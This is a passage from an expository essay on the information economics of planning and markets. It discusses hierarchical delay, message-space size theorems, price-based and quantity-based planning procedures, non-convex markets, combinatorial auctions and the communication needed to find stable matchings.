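But no number of officials can remove the delay altogether. In 1934 the economist Nicholas Kaldor argued that an enterprise cannot simply hire more coordinating ability, because every decision has to be compared with all the others and so "must therefore pass through a single brain". Van Zandt and Radner (1996), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, quote him with approval but explain the limit differently. In their model the information is late because combining it takes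 time, however many people do it, even though the person at the top isn't overloaded.

### Stale decisions

A delay of 16 steps does no harm if nothing changes in the meantime. In a later version of the paper, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) examined when delay matters by studying an organisation that must forecast the total demand of n sales offices every period while new reports keep arriving. They assume an "iron law of delay". If combining two items takes a day, a decision can draw on at most 2 items from the past day, 4 from the past two days and 1,024 from the past ten. With 50,000 offices, at least 48,976 of the latest reports would not influence a decision until they were more than ten days old.

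The limit comes from having to combine information, not from the amount of work. Suppose n firms each have to pick the better of two projects. With one official per firm, they can all finish in one period. If the firms merge and want the best n of all 2n projects, the choice takes more than log₂ n periods, even with unlimited staff, because the comparisons depend on each other.

Van Zandt and Radner found that large organisations need not forecast worse than small ones. They compared the cost per sales office at different sizes, with and without limits on processing, under several assumptions about demand and the cost of mistakes. Returns to scale are decreasing if the cost per office eventually rises with size.

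| Demand at the sales offices | Cost of errors | Returns to scale with unlimited processing | Returns to scale when processing takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares unpredictable shocks | Square of the total error | Decreasing | Decreasing |
| Independent | Square of the total error | Constant | Eventually decreasing |
| One common trend plus random noise | Depends on the average error | Increasing | Increasing |
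| General | Depends on the average error | Eventually increasing | Can be decreasing |

When demand at all the offices follows one trend, a large organisation can forecast as a small one does, by reading a few fresh reports and scaling up the result. This avoids the delay of reading every report and spreads the cost of the forecast over more sales. When the offices' demands are independent, a few reports reveal little about the other offices. The organisation can still act like many small ones at once, with a forecast for each group of offices, but someone must then add up the forecasts, and by that time they are out of date. As the organisation grows, most of its information becomes so old that the organisation does no better than one that ignores its reports.

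A planner is well placed to tell whether demand is rising across the whole country, because many people's spending moves together. The breakdowns, late trains and half-empty steamers in Hayek's examples are closer to being independent of one another. Hayek made a similar point about speed in 1940, in a passage that Van Zandt and Radner quote. He thought the practical question about Lange's method was how quickly it would adjust to daily changes, not whether it would eventually reach the right answer.

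The 1996 version includes a case in which one person should make each decision alone, even though extra managers cost nothing, because reading a subordinate's report takes time that could be spent on fresher data. Van Zandt and Radner compare this to choosing today's newspaper over a summary of the previous five days' news.

Delegation lets some decisions use fresher information but makes others rely on older information. In Van Zandt's 1994 example, offices divide a resource among shops whose needs keep changing. If one central office does this for 1,024 shops, its decisions rest on information 14 periods old. If it instead divides the resource among 32 divisions, each of which divides its share among 32 shops, the divisions' information is only 9 periods old, but the centre's is 18. The number of calculations rises slightly, from 3,073 to 3,201. The divisions use the freshest information,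 as Hayek recommended, and the centre decides only how much each division gets.

*Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt 2002) shows that if managers cost nothing and the hierarchy can always add another tier, delay does not limit its size, because even coordination based on old information is worth something. If managers must be paid, a new top office eventually costs more than its old information is worth. The number of shops then cannot exceed W^(1/ln b), where b is the share of its value that information keeps after each further period of delay, and W is the cost of dealing with one subordinate as a fraction of the value of perfectly fresh information about that subordinate.

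With W at one half, the limit is about 740,000 shops if information keeps 95 per cent of its value each period, 720 if it keeps 90 per cent, and 22 if it keeps 80 per cent. These figures leave out some of the delay, so the true limits are lower. They are also very sensitive to b, which balance sheets don't show. If managers worked twice as fast for the same pay per task, the limit of 720 would rise to its square, about 518,000. Van Zandt warns that faster processing probably also speeds up the changes an organisation must track, since its competitors get the same equipment. The model has no market through which separate hierarchies could coordinate, and he expects that adding one would lower the limit.

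### What a total leaves out

Officials can work through a tree so quickly because each receives two figures and passes on only one. If the 100,000 warehouses from earlier each report their stock as one of 1,024 levels, the reports contain a million bits. The total stock is at most about 102 million, which fits into 27 bits. The official at the top learns how much stock the country has but nothing about where it is.

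A central authority can sometimes allocate a resource well using only summary reports. In Van Zandt's 1994 model, each shop has an ideal amount of the resource, and its loss is the square of the difference between that amount and what it gets. Suppose the two shops in division A would like 10 and 30 units, and the two in division B would like 20 each. Each division reports a total of 40. The centre has only 60 units to meet the total demand of 80, so it gives each division 30. Division A then gives each of its shops 5 units less than its ideal, so they get 5 and 25. This allocation has the smallest possible total loss, and the centre needed only the two reported totals to achieve it.

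It works because the divisions kept the details and made the final decisions. If the centre had to supply each shop itself and knew only the totals, it would give every shop 15, and the losses in division A would rise from 50 to 250. It also works because the same shortfall harms every shop equally. If a hospital and a cinema each want 10 units of electricity, a total of 20 doesn't show that the hospital needs them much more. The division could also report how fast its losses rise as supplies fall, and perhaps one or two other figures. But somebody has to decide in advance which figures to collect, so Hayek's complaint about statistics still applies.

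### Is bandwidth the real limit?

C4SS's *The Economic Bandwidth Problem*, an essay from an anarchist think tank that favours markets, argues that modern socialists who expect computers to make planning work have misunderstood the problem. Even unlimited computing power is useless if the data bear little relation to reality, and the essay expects the data to be poor because people lose some of what they know when they put it into words, and listeners lose more. It infers that individuals who act on their own knowledge will do better than hierarchies or committees, which have to communicate before they act. It concedes that markets also fail to convey everything, but holds that they fail less badly.

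The essay usefully corrects the idea that a big enough computer would settle the matter. But it gives no measurements, and it does not distinguish the speed of a channel from what people lose when they turn experience into a message. Engineers can increase the speed almost at will, but that does not reduce the loss. The argument also sets too high a standard, since a planner needs enough information to choose well, not the whole of anyone's experience. A cannery has to report how much a shortage of tin would cost it, but not what it is like to run a cannery.

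Sims distinguishes sending information from using it. He thinks that for most individuals the "wiring", such as telephone lines and subscriptions, is a small expense compared with the effort of turning information into decisions, and a fibre-optic cable cannot replace the decision-maker. Some information also has to be produced by costly investigation. Bits are a poor measure of that cost, because a clinical trial, a focus group on packaging and a glance outside to check for rain can each yield exactly one bit.

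The 12 million weekly corrections in the earlier Soviet example show how much these requirements can differ. Each correction has to identify one of 12 million products (24 bits), one of that product's 100 inputs (7 bits) and one of, say, 1,024 possible amounts (10 bits), for a total of 41 bits. A week's corrections come to 492 million bits, which one broadband line of 50 million bits a second would carry in about ten seconds.

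People take in information much more slowly. At Ashby's two bits a letter, somebody who reads 250 five-letter words a minute takes in 2,500 bits a minute, or about 1.2 million in an eight-hour day. This figure, like Ashby's 500 bits a minute for dictation, is a rough assumption, not a measurement. At 2,500 bits a minute, 82 people could read all the corrections in a five-day week, each reading about one a second, which would leave no time to think about them. If an official needed five minutes to work out what each correction meant for the plan, the ministry would need 25,000 officials, and combining their conclusions would cause further delays. Software can do much of this work when a correction's consequences follow from a fixed rule, and AI models may be able to do it when they don't.

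The factories also have to find out what has changed. If it takes ten minutes to notice, measure and check each correction, an average establishment's 240 weekly corrections take 40 hours, or one full-time employee. Across 50,000 establishments, that is 50,000 people, twice as many as the ministry needs to consider the results. If 20 per cent of the figures changed each week instead of 1 per cent, each establishment would need 20 people and the country a million. Sensors and automatic records in the factories can reduce this work, but computers at the centre cannot.

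If the number of establishments doubled, the centre would have twice as many corrections to take in, but each establishment would still need only one employee to report its own. An establishment's reporting work would grow only if its circumstances changed more often or the centre asked for finer detail, such as separate figures for each place and week.

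## Can prices do the job with less information than a plan?

Hayek compared the price system with only one alternative, a planner who collects every fact. Showing that prices need the least information required comparing them with every possible way of allocating goods, including untried ones. Economists did this in the 1970s for convex economies, which have divisible goods and no fixed costs. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, no process can confirm an efficient allocation with fewer numbers than a list of prices and trades. (An allocation is efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.) Because a planner can announce prices too, the result has limited force as an argument against planning.

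### Hurwicz's framework

Economists already had two theorems linking prices to efficiency. In a convex economy, trade at competitive prices leads to an efficient allocation, and every efficient allocation has prices that support it after a suitable redistribution of wealth. Segal points out in the survey *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* that neither theorem shows that prices are necessary for efficiency. Even if competitive prices are enough, a shorter message of another kind might be too. Finding the prices that support a given allocation also takes full information about the economy, and a planner with that information could impose the allocation directly.

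In 1960 the American economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced a way to compare economic systems. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), he defined a mechanism as a system in which people send messages to each other or to a centre, and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. Markets and central planning are both mechanisms in this sense, so they can be compared by how large their messages have to be. Under the planning that Hayek attacked, each person's message is a complete description of their circumstances.

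Mount and Reiter (1974), in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, gave a practical reason to care how much information a policy requires. An American law let the government recover "excess profits" on defence contracts after considering each firm's efficiency and technical expertise. To apply it properly, the board in charge would have had to study the technology of each contractor and its rivals. Mount and Reiter expected that a board without enough staff would do some easier task instead, so the policy in practice would differ from the one Congress wrote.

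### Announcing, accepting and rejecting

Mount and Reiter model only the message on which a negotiation settles, not the back-and-forth that leads to it. Somebody announces a message, and each person accepts or rejects it knowing only their own tastes and possessions. If everyone accepts, a fixed rule determines an allocation from the message. For the process to work, every economy it covers must have at least one message that everyone would accept, and any allocation reached this way must be efficient.

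Segal illustrates this with one object and two people, each of whom values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Suppose Anna values it at 1 and Ben at 3, and the announcement is "the price is 2 and Ben gets it". Anna accepts because she would not pay more than 2, and Ben accepts because he would pay at least 2. Their acceptance proves that Ben values the object at least as much as Anna does, though neither has stated a value. Reporting both values would take 4 bits, but 2 bits are enough because four well-chosen announcements, each with its own price, cover every case. Segal also shows that any message proving the allocation efficient must contain enough information to work out a price like this one.

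In a whole economy, the announcement lists a price for every good and a trade for every person, and whatever some people buy, others sell. Each person checks that they can afford their trade and prefer no other trade they can afford. If everyone accepts, the announcement is a competitive equilibrium.

The allocation is also efficient. Suppose some other allocation made Anna better off and nobody worse off. Anna's new goods would have to cost more than she can afford, or she would have chosen them already. Everyone else's new goods would have to cost at least as much as their present ones, or they could have afforded something better. The new allocation would therefore cost more in total than the present one, which is impossible because both divide the same goods at the same prices.

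### Counting the numbers

With L goods there are L prices, but only their ratios matter, so L − 1 numbers describe them. Each person's purchases must equal their sales in value, so anyone who knows the prices and L − 1 of a person's trades can work out the last one. Since all trades balance, the last person's trades follow from everyone else's. The announcement therefore needs

(L − 1) + (N − 1)(L − 1) = N(L − 1)

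numbers for N people. Economists call this count the dimension of the message space. Suppose three people trade flour and oil, and a litre of oil costs 2 kg of flour. If one person buys 3 litres and another buys 1, the third must be selling 4 litres for 8 kg of flour. The message needs only three numbers, which are the price and the two purchases.

To prove that nothing smaller will do, Mount and Reiter considered economies in which each person spends fixed shares of their income on each good, which economists call Cobb-Douglas preferences. Suppose each person starts with the same goods in two of these economies, A and B, and everyone in both accepts the same message, which then leads to the same allocation. If one person in A is replaced by their counterpart from B, everyone still accepts the message, because each person looks only at their own circumstances. The allocation must therefore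 be efficient in the mixed economy too. This means the newcomer must be willing to swap goods at the same rates as everyone else, since otherwise two people could both gain by trading. So people in A and B are willing to swap goods at the same rates. Because their spending shares are fixed, their holdings and swapping rates determine those shares exactly, so A and B must be the same economy.

Each such economy thus needs its own message. Each of N people has L − 1 shares that can vary freely, so the message must hold at least N(L − 1) numbers. The same minimum applies to any process that handles a wider range of tastes, because it must handle these economies too. Hurwicz reached the same result independently. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the minimum from pure exchange to convex economies with production.

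With 1,000 people and 100 goods, the announcement contains 99 prices and 999 × 99 = 98,901 trades, or 99,000 numbers in total. How much shorter this is than a full report of people's preferences depends on how complicated those preferences are. If a person's satisfaction is a quadratic function of what they consume, describing it takes 100 coefficients for the goods, 100 for their squares and 4,950 for pairs of goods. One of these 5,150 is redundant because multiplying them all by the same positive number changes nobody's choices. Full reports from everyone would contain about 5.15 million numbers, 52 times as many as the announcement. The table assumes 1,000 people whose possessions the planner already knows.

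| Goods | Prices and trades | Full report, fixed spending shares | Full report, quadratic preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 64,000 |
| 100 | 99,000 | 99,000 | 5.15 million |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 999,000 | 501 million |

Prices save no information if people spend fixed shares of their budgets on each good, because each person could report 99 shares and the planner would know everything. If one number described each person's preferences, a full report would be shorter than the list of prices and trades. But no finite list of numbers can fully describe general convex preferences. Prices save information to the extent that people have complicated tastes that are mostly irrelevant to the allocation.

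### Many numbers in one

The theorem needs a further condition, because in principle a single number can carry any amount of information. For example, alternating the digits of 0.500 and 0.300 combines them into one number, 0.530000. A similar code could pack all 99,000 numbers into one, which would make the competitive process look wasteful.

Mount and Reiter ruled out packing two numbers into one by alternating their digits. Their continuity condition requires, roughly, that a small change in the economy not force a sudden jump in the message. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, ruled out packing by measuring the distance between messages by what they mean. A small error in a packed message can greatly change its meaning. For example, 0.530000 packs 0.500 and 0.300, but if it arrives as 0.529999, the receiver unpacks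 0.599 and 0.299, so an error of one millionth raises the first number by about a fifth. Packing also saves no bits, because two three-digit numbers still take six digits.

The choice of measure affects the result. In *On the informational size of message spaces*, Walker compared several definitions of informational size and showed that the competitive process is the most economical with information under some of them, including the one he found most appealing, but not under others.

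At roughly 20 bits a number, the announcement's 99,000 numbers come to about 2 million bits and the full quadratic report to 103 million. The broadband line in the earlier example would carry the announcement in 0.04 seconds and the full report in about two, so saving transmission time is hardly a reason to prefer prices in an economy of this size. A better reason is that nobody knows the 5,149 coefficients that describe their own tastes, and working them out would take far longer than sending them. Segal treats the effort of working out one's own preferences as a separate burden of communication.

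### Only the competitive process

Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, went further and proved that the competitive process is the only one that achieves the minimum. His conditions are that:

- the process always leads to an efficient allocation;
- it leaves nobody worse off than if they had kept what they started with;
- each person responds only to their own circumstances;
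- the message space has N(L − 1) dimensions and is all in one piece;
- each economy with fixed spending shares has exactly one acceptable message, which varies continuously with the economy;
- the messages for these economies form a closed set, which means that it includes its own boundary.

Any process that satisfies all of these is the competitive process with its messages relabelled.

The earlier minimum does not require that nobody ends up worse off than without trading. It does require that everyone ends up with some of every good, because a rule that hands everything to one person is efficient and needs no messages. Jordan gives an example of why his theorem needs the stronger condition that nobody ends up worse off. In it, everyone agrees to trade as if they cared twice as much about bread as they do. The result is still efficient, because everyone's swapping rates change by the same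 factor, and the messages do not get longer. But bread is now too expensive, and some of the people who buy it may end up worse off than if they had not traded.

The competitive process's advantage over other processes can be tiny. Jordan also considers a process that maximises the sum of the logarithms of everyone's utility, one measure of total welfare, while leaving nobody worse off. This process needs NL numbers, or 100,000 in the example, only 1 per cent more than the competitive process.

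The planner could not avoid prices either. The messages in Jordan's welfare process contain a shadow price for each good, which is the gain from having one more unit of it. Segal (2007) proved in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* that the messages of any efficient process, continuous or not, must reveal enough to construct prices that support the allocation. This result is about information, so it holds even if everyone is honest and wants to help.

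### Finding the prices

These theorems are only about confirming that an allocation is efficient. Segal describes the announcer as an omniscient oracle who just has to prove this to an outsider. Real markets and planners have to find an efficient allocation, and in some problems finding one takes exponentially more communication than confirming it.

One way to search is to announce trial prices, let people say what they would buy and sell, and raise the prices of goods in short supply. In the example, each round takes 99 prices and 99,000 replies. After 52 rounds, the search has used as many numbers as a full report of everyone's quadratic preferences. According to Segal, the search is fast when goods are substitutes, so that a rise in the price of one increases demand for the others, but it is not guaranteed to be fast in general.

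Jordan's theorem and the minimum of N(L − 1) numbers also assume a convex economy. Segal's result about prices covers indivisible goods too, though the prices may then have to differ from person to person. All of these theorems assume that people answer honestly even when they could gain by lying.

N(L − 1) doubles when the number of people doubles, and roughly quadruples if the number of goods doubles too. In a real economy most people buy only a small fraction of all goods, so most of the trades on the full list would be zero. Each person needs only the 99 prices and their own 99 trades, or 198 numbers, whether the economy has a thousand people or a million. Something still has to keep the separate messages consistent. Segal cites a result of Marschak and Reichelstein that if people can only communicate in pairs, some of them must become coordinators who pass prices between the others.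 Wholesalers and brokers do this in real markets, and their workload is part of the burden of using prices.

### A planner can announce prices

The oracle in these theorems looks more like Lange's planning board than a market. The mathematics does not require the oracle to be a private trader, so market socialists could claim the results as support for their own schemes. In 1929 the American economist Fred Taylor proposed that a socialist state find the right prices by trial and error. Chander (1983), in *On the Informational Size of Message Spaces for Efficient Resource Allocation*, proved that a process modelled on Taylor's idea needs no more dimensions than any other decentralised process with similar properties.

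In Lange's version, the board publishes prices for capital goods and materials. It tells managers to use the cheapest combination of inputs and to expand output until the cost of one more unit equals its price. Suppose that at a price of 100, firms order 1,100 tonnes of tin and the mines offer 1,000. The board raises the price to 110, and orders fall to 1,040 while offers rise to 1,020. At 112.50 both are 1,025, and the board stops, without having learned why anyone wanted tin or how the mines work. Lange thought a board would need fewer trials than a competitive market, because it could see more of the economy than any private businessman.

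The board also needs only the total shortage or surplus of each good, and officials or warehouses can add up the orders on the way. With 100 goods, it would receive 100 totals per round whether there were a thousand firms or a million, though adding them up would take a little longer with a million. The load on the centre in each round therefore grows only with the number of goods, which is strong evidence against the idea that a planner must be overwhelmed as the number of producers rises.

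A weakness of trial and error is that the plans don't fit together until the search ends. If the board stops early, firms will have ordered more tin than exists. Other economists designed procedures to deal with this or to avoid prices altogether.

In 1967 the French economist Edmond Malinvaud described a procedure in which the centre announces prices, each firm replies with its most profitable production plan, and the centre keeps the replies. Suppose a steelworks has said at one set of prices that it could turn 100 tonnes of coal into 60 tonnes of steel, and at another that it could turn 200 into 100. In a convex economy it can also do any mixture of the two, such as making 80 tonnes of steel from 150 of coal. The centre finds the best overall plan that uses only such mixtures, and announces that plan's shadow prices in the next round. It always has a workable plan, which never gets worse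 from one round to the next. But it must keep every firm's proposals separate, rather than only their totals. After 20 rounds with 1,000 firms, it has to decide how much weight to give each of 20,000 proposals.

In 1969 the British economist Geoffrey Heal proposed a way to plan without prices. The centre gives each firm a quantity of each input, and the firm reports how much a little more of it would be worth. If two factories each have 50 megawatt-hours of electricity, and one more would add £60 of output at the first and £40 at the second, the centre moves some electricity to the first. It continues until both report the same figure. Each step gives a workable plan with a higher value of output. But the procedure can stop at a plan that only a large change would improve, which is a serious risk when production has fixed costs.

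The American economist Martin Weitzman published a planning procedure in 1970 in which the centre sends out production targets. The first targets are too optimistic. Suppose the centre asks a steelworks for 120 tonnes of steel from 100 tonnes of coal. The works replies that it can make only 100, and that each extra tonne would take 1.5 tonnes of coal. In a convex economy, each extra tonne of steel takes at least as much coal as the one before, so the centre now knows that 120 tonnes would take at least 130 tonnes of coal, and it revises its targets. The targets become more realistic in each round, but the plan may not be workable until the last round.

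The table compares the messages in each round for 1,000 firms that all use or make each of 100 goods.

| Procedure | Centre sends | Each firm replies with | Numbers reaching the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lange | 99 prices, the same for every firm | Its orders and deliveries | 100 as totals, or 100,000 if nobody adds them up |
| Malinvaud | 99 prices, the same for every firm | Its most profitable plan | 100,000 |
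| Heal | 100,000 quantities, different for each firm | The value of a little more of each good | 100,000 |
| Weitzman | 100,000 targets, different for each firm | Its nearest workable plan and the rates at which it could swap goods | 199,000 |

Prices clearly require less information than a plan, because the centre can send the same list to everyone and, in Lange's procedure, needs only totals in return. Hayek's point about the economy of knowledge therefore applies to a planner who uses prices as well as to a market.

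Sometimes a planner can allocate a resource well with only one message from each firm. Groves and Hart, in *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, studied a large number of firms with a shared goal. Each firm calculates its demand for a resource from its own information, and the planner gives firms what they ask for until the resource runs out, after which the rest get nothing. In this model, as the number of firms grows, output per firm approaches what the planner could achieve with every firm's full information. This is probably because total demand is more predictable with many firms, so the resource rarely runs out early or goes to waste.

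In Lange's procedure, the centre's workload depends on what counts as a separate good. With the 12 million Soviet products, the board would have to set 12 million prices, or 12 billion if each product had its own price in each of a thousand places. Software could easily raise the price of whatever ran short. But Hayek objected in 1940 that firms build much machinery and most ships to special order. The board cannot set a ship's price by watching stocks if the yard will build that ship only once. It would have to judge the price from that ship's costs and uses, as the shipyard and its customer do when they negotiate.

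## What happens when goods are indivisible or production has fixed costs?

In a convex economy, prices let people confirm that an allocation is efficient with little communication, but much of a real economy isn't convex. Half a locomotive is useless, some machines are useless without others, and a steelworks costs almost as much to run half-empty as full. In such cases, there may be no set of prices, one for each good, at which supply matches demand. Nisan and Segal worked out how much people must then communicate to find the best allocation. In the worst case, it is far more than any planner or market could handle.

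### Two berths and two ships

Suppose a port has two adjacent berths, east and west. Anna's long ship needs both, which together are worth £3,000 to her, while one alone is worth nothing. Ben's boat needs only one, and either is worth £2,000 to him. The best allocation gives Anna both berths.

No pair of berth prices would give Anna both berths. Each berth has to cost at least 2 to keep Ben from buying it, so both together cost at least 4, and Anna will pay only 3.

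The port could offer one berth for 2 or both for 3. Anna would then take both and Ben neither. But their choices would not prove that this allocation is best. If Anna also valued the east berth alone at 2, she would still be willing to take both at these prices, even though giving her the east berth and Ben the west one would be worth 4.

The prices can prove that Anna should get both berths only if they differ between her and Ben. Suppose the port offers Anna either berth free or both for 2, and charges Ben 2 whether he takes one berth or both. Anna takes both, and Ben buys nothing because he would not gain from either offer. Her choice shows that she would lose at least 2 by giving up a berth, and his shows that he would gain at most 2 by getting it. The port has to name three prices for Anna, one for each possible bundle, and Ben's prices follow from hers.

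### More than a billion prices

With L items there are 2^L − 1 possible bundles, which is 3 for two items, 7 for three and 1,073,741,823 for thirty. Nisan and Segal proved that if people's preferences can take any form, every procedure that always finds the best allocation must reveal at least that many numbers, even with only two people. One person's complete description of their preferences takes the same number, and that is enough for two people, because one can report everything and the other can pick the best division. Using bundle prices therefore requires at least as much communication as a full report from one person. The number of bundles can stay large even when buyers want only small ones. Nisan and Segal (2002) point out in an earlier draft, *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems*, that a buyer who never wants more than six of thirty items still has over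 half a million bundles to value.

The proof swaps people between economies, much as Mount and Reiter's did for convex ones. For any person, we can construct a rival such that every way of dividing the goods between the two is equally good. The rival values each bundle at what the first person would lose by giving it up if they held all the goods. Anna's rival, Dan, therefore values either berth alone at 3 and both together at 3. Clara values both berths at 3, the east berth alone at 1 and the west berth alone at nothing, so her rival, Emil, values the east berth alone at 3, the west alone at 2 and both at 3.

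Suppose the pair Anna and Dan and the pair Clara and Emil both accepted the same message, leading to the same allocation. Each person judges a message only by their own preferences, so the pair Anna and Emil would accept it too, and so would Clara and Dan. The table gives the total value of each division for these mixed pairs.

| Division | Anna and Emil | Clara and Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Both berths to the woman | 3 | 3 |
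| East to the woman, west to the man | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| West to the woman, east to the man | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Both berths to the man | 3 | 3 |

Giving the woman only the east berth is the only allocation that fails Anna and Emil and the only one that suits Clara and Dan, so no allocation suits both pairs. Anna and Clara therefore need different messages. The same argument applies to any two people whose preferences differ, so there must be as many messages as there are possible preferences, and telling those apart takes 2^L − 1 numbers.

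The theorem covers preferences that no short rule could summarise, but nobody holds a billion unrelated valuations. A shipping company that values berths using a timetable and a formula for fuel costs could send the port the timetable and the formula. If every participant could do this, a planner could collect all the preferences but would still have to compute the best plan. How far the worst case applies to a real economy depends on how briefly its firms could describe what they know, which Nisan and Segal did not study.

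### Settling for less than the best

The simplest way to get part of the available value is to sell all the goods as one bundle to whoever values it most. This secures at least half of the best possible total with two people, and at least 1/N with N people, because no one values a share more than the whole.

Doing better can require far more communication. Nisan and Segal proved that, with two people, a procedure that guarantees more than half of the maximum total value needs at least one bit for every bundle containing exactly half of the items. With 40 items this is about 138 billion bits, which they calculated would take a typist 164 years to enter. The broadband line in the earlier examples, at 50 million bits a second, would take 46 minutes. But as the table shows, adding more items soon makes even a faster line too slow.

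| Items | Possible bundles | Bits needed to guarantee more than half | Time on the broadband line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 252 | Almost none |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 155 million | 3 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 138 billion | 46 minutes |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 126 trillion | 29 days |
| 60 | 1.2 quintillion | 118 quadrillion | 75 years |

The bound is much weaker when many people share the items. For N people and L items it is 0.69 × e^(L/2N²) / N² bits. With ten people and 1,000 items that is about one bit, which is too small to rule anything out, but with 10,000 items it exceeds 10¹⁹ bits. Simple methods can also beat the single bundle when there are many people. In one, each person names the bundle with the highest value to them divided by the square root of its size. The person with the highest ratio takes their bundle and leaves, and the rest choose again from what remains.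 This guarantees 1/√L of the best total. With 100 people and 100 items, that is 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the single bundle.

These guarantees are for the worst case, and typical cases may be easier. Nisan and Segal found probability distributions for which even the average case takes exponentially many bits, but they did not claim that the distributions are realistic.

How much people can achieve with moderate communication depends mostly on how the items relate to each other in their preferences. Computer scientists call communication moderate if the number of bits grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of items and people. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) lists the best guarantees known for several kinds of preferences. The table combines them with results from Nisan and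 Segal.

| Preferences | Share of the best total that moderate communication can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Shrinks in proportion to 1/√L |
| Two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values | 50% |
| Each extra item adds less, the more one already has | At least 63%, and at most 82% |
| Items are substitutes, so a dearer item never reduces demand for the others | 100% |
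| Items are identical | As close to 100% as desired |

When items are substitutes, a price for each item is enough. Nisan and Segal also gave a way to find the prices. The centre announces item prices and a target gain for each person. Anyone who can beat their target names a bundle that does so, and the centre revises the figures. The number of rounds grows only moderately with the number of items and people. The method depends on the substitutes condition, which is demanding. Under the slightly weaker condition of diminishing value, an exact answer again takes exponentially many numbers.

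When items are identical, accepting a slightly worse division can greatly reduce the communication needed. Suppose two buyers are dividing a million bolts, and each values the whole lot at £1,000. If their preferences can take any form, finding the exact best division requires communicating a million numbers. Each buyer could instead report the 100 quantities at which their holding becomes worth another £10. Each quantity takes 20 bits, so a report takes 2,000 bits, and the total value of the resulting division is less than £20 below the best possible. With two million bolts, each report would need only another 100 bits.

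Qiu and colleagues proved that buyers can add to the difficulty even when their preferences are easy to describe. Adding buyers who each want one particular bundle and nothing else can lower the guarantee from 50 per cent to 33 per cent, because their demands tie together items that the centre could otherwise have allocated separately.

### Fixed costs and a markup

Suppose two plants make the same good, and each can make up to 100 tonnes. The first costs £1,000 to run and the second £2,000, however much they make, so at full capacity the good costs £10 a tonne at the first and £20 at the second. At a price of £p a tonne, buyers want 240 − 5p tonnes. Below £20, only the first plant can cover its cost, so supply is at most 100 tonnes, but buyers want more than 140. Above £20, both plants run at capacity and supply 200 tonnes, but buyers want less than 140. At £20, the second plant breaks even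 by making either 100 tonnes or nothing, so supply is either 200 or 100 tonnes, but buyers want 140. No price therefore balances supply and demand.

*A Walrasian Mechanism with Markups for Nonconvex Markets* (Milgrom and Watt, 2025) solves this by charging buyers a fixed percentage more than sellers receive. If plants receive £20 and buyers pay £28, a markup of 40 per cent, buyers want exactly the 100 tonnes that the first plant makes, and the second plant would earn no more by producing than by staying idle. Everyone gets what they would choose at the price they face, and the market operator needs to announce only the markup in addition to the usual prices and quantities.

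Milgrom and Watt also show how to put an upper bound on the loss without knowing the best plan. The loss can't exceed the value of any unsold output plus what people would gain if they could trade freely at the producers' price. In the example nothing goes unsold, and buyers would gain £160 if they could buy 140 tonnes at £20, so the plan is at most £160 worse than the best. It is in fact the best, worth £2,800, because running the second plant would cost £2,000 and give buyers output worth only £1,800.

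The possible loss depends on the size of the largest plant, not on the number of participants, so as a percentage it shrinks towards zero as the market grows. A market with a thousand such plants would have perhaps one whose output didn't match demand. A larger economy therefore makes the problem easier, both for a market and for a planner who announces prices, but a plant that is large compared with its market remains a problem.

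Electricity markets face these difficulties every day because power stations cost money to start up. *Pricing Optimal Outcomes in Coupled and Non-Convex Markets* (2022) calls the conditions for exact item prices very restrictive, but says these markets still need a uniform price per unit. Many operators set such a price and then pay some producers extra to cover their fixed costs, which gives producers a reason to exaggerate those costs. Milgrom and Watt report that in tests on European wholesale markets, the markup method ran considerably faster than the approach with extra payments and lost little value, while the extra payments left large deficits. *Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets* (2025) finds that with many small producers and consumers, ordinary unit prices nearly clear the market and waste very little.

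### Matching people, and taking turns

Some allocations have to satisfy both sides, as when n doctors each rank n hospital posts and the hospitals rank the doctors. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital prefer each other to the partners they have. *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* (Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues, 2014) proves that finding a stable matching, or checking that a proposed one is stable, can require communicating on the order of n² bits. This remains true if the procedure can use randomness, or if the matching only has to share most of its pairs with a stable one. Doubling the number of doctors and posts can therefore quadruple the information needed. *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Stable Roommates Solvability* (2025) proves the same growth for a single group of people who pair off among themselves.

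This proves faster than linear growth, which Polanyi's counts of pairs did not. The proof covers the worst case, in which many of the n² possible pairings matter. When rankings are random, the standard method, in which one side makes offers and the other provisionally accepts the best so far, takes about n log n offers on average. For 10,000 doctors that is around 100,000 offers instead of up to 100 million. The broadband line could carry complete rankings from 10,000 doctors and 10,000 hospitals in under a minute, but no doctor could visit 10,000 hospitals to rank them.

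Exchanging messages in several rounds greatly reduces the communication needed. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* studies n people who each want one item from a private list of acceptable ones. If everyone reports only once, nobody knows which items others want, so many ask for the same ones. In the procedure with several rounds, each person without an item asks for a random favourite at current prices. The price of every requested item then rises slightly, and one of the people who asked for it gets it for now. After a number of rounds proportional to log n, nearly as many people as possible have an item.

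If a million people each send about 20 bits a round, the number of successful matches may fall short of the maximum by a factor of about 1,000 after one round, but only 100 after two and 10 after five (ignoring constant factors). The paper presents its results as support for Hayek, but it concedes in a footnote that planning of the Lange–Lerner kind can essentially simulate a market.

### Making honesty pay

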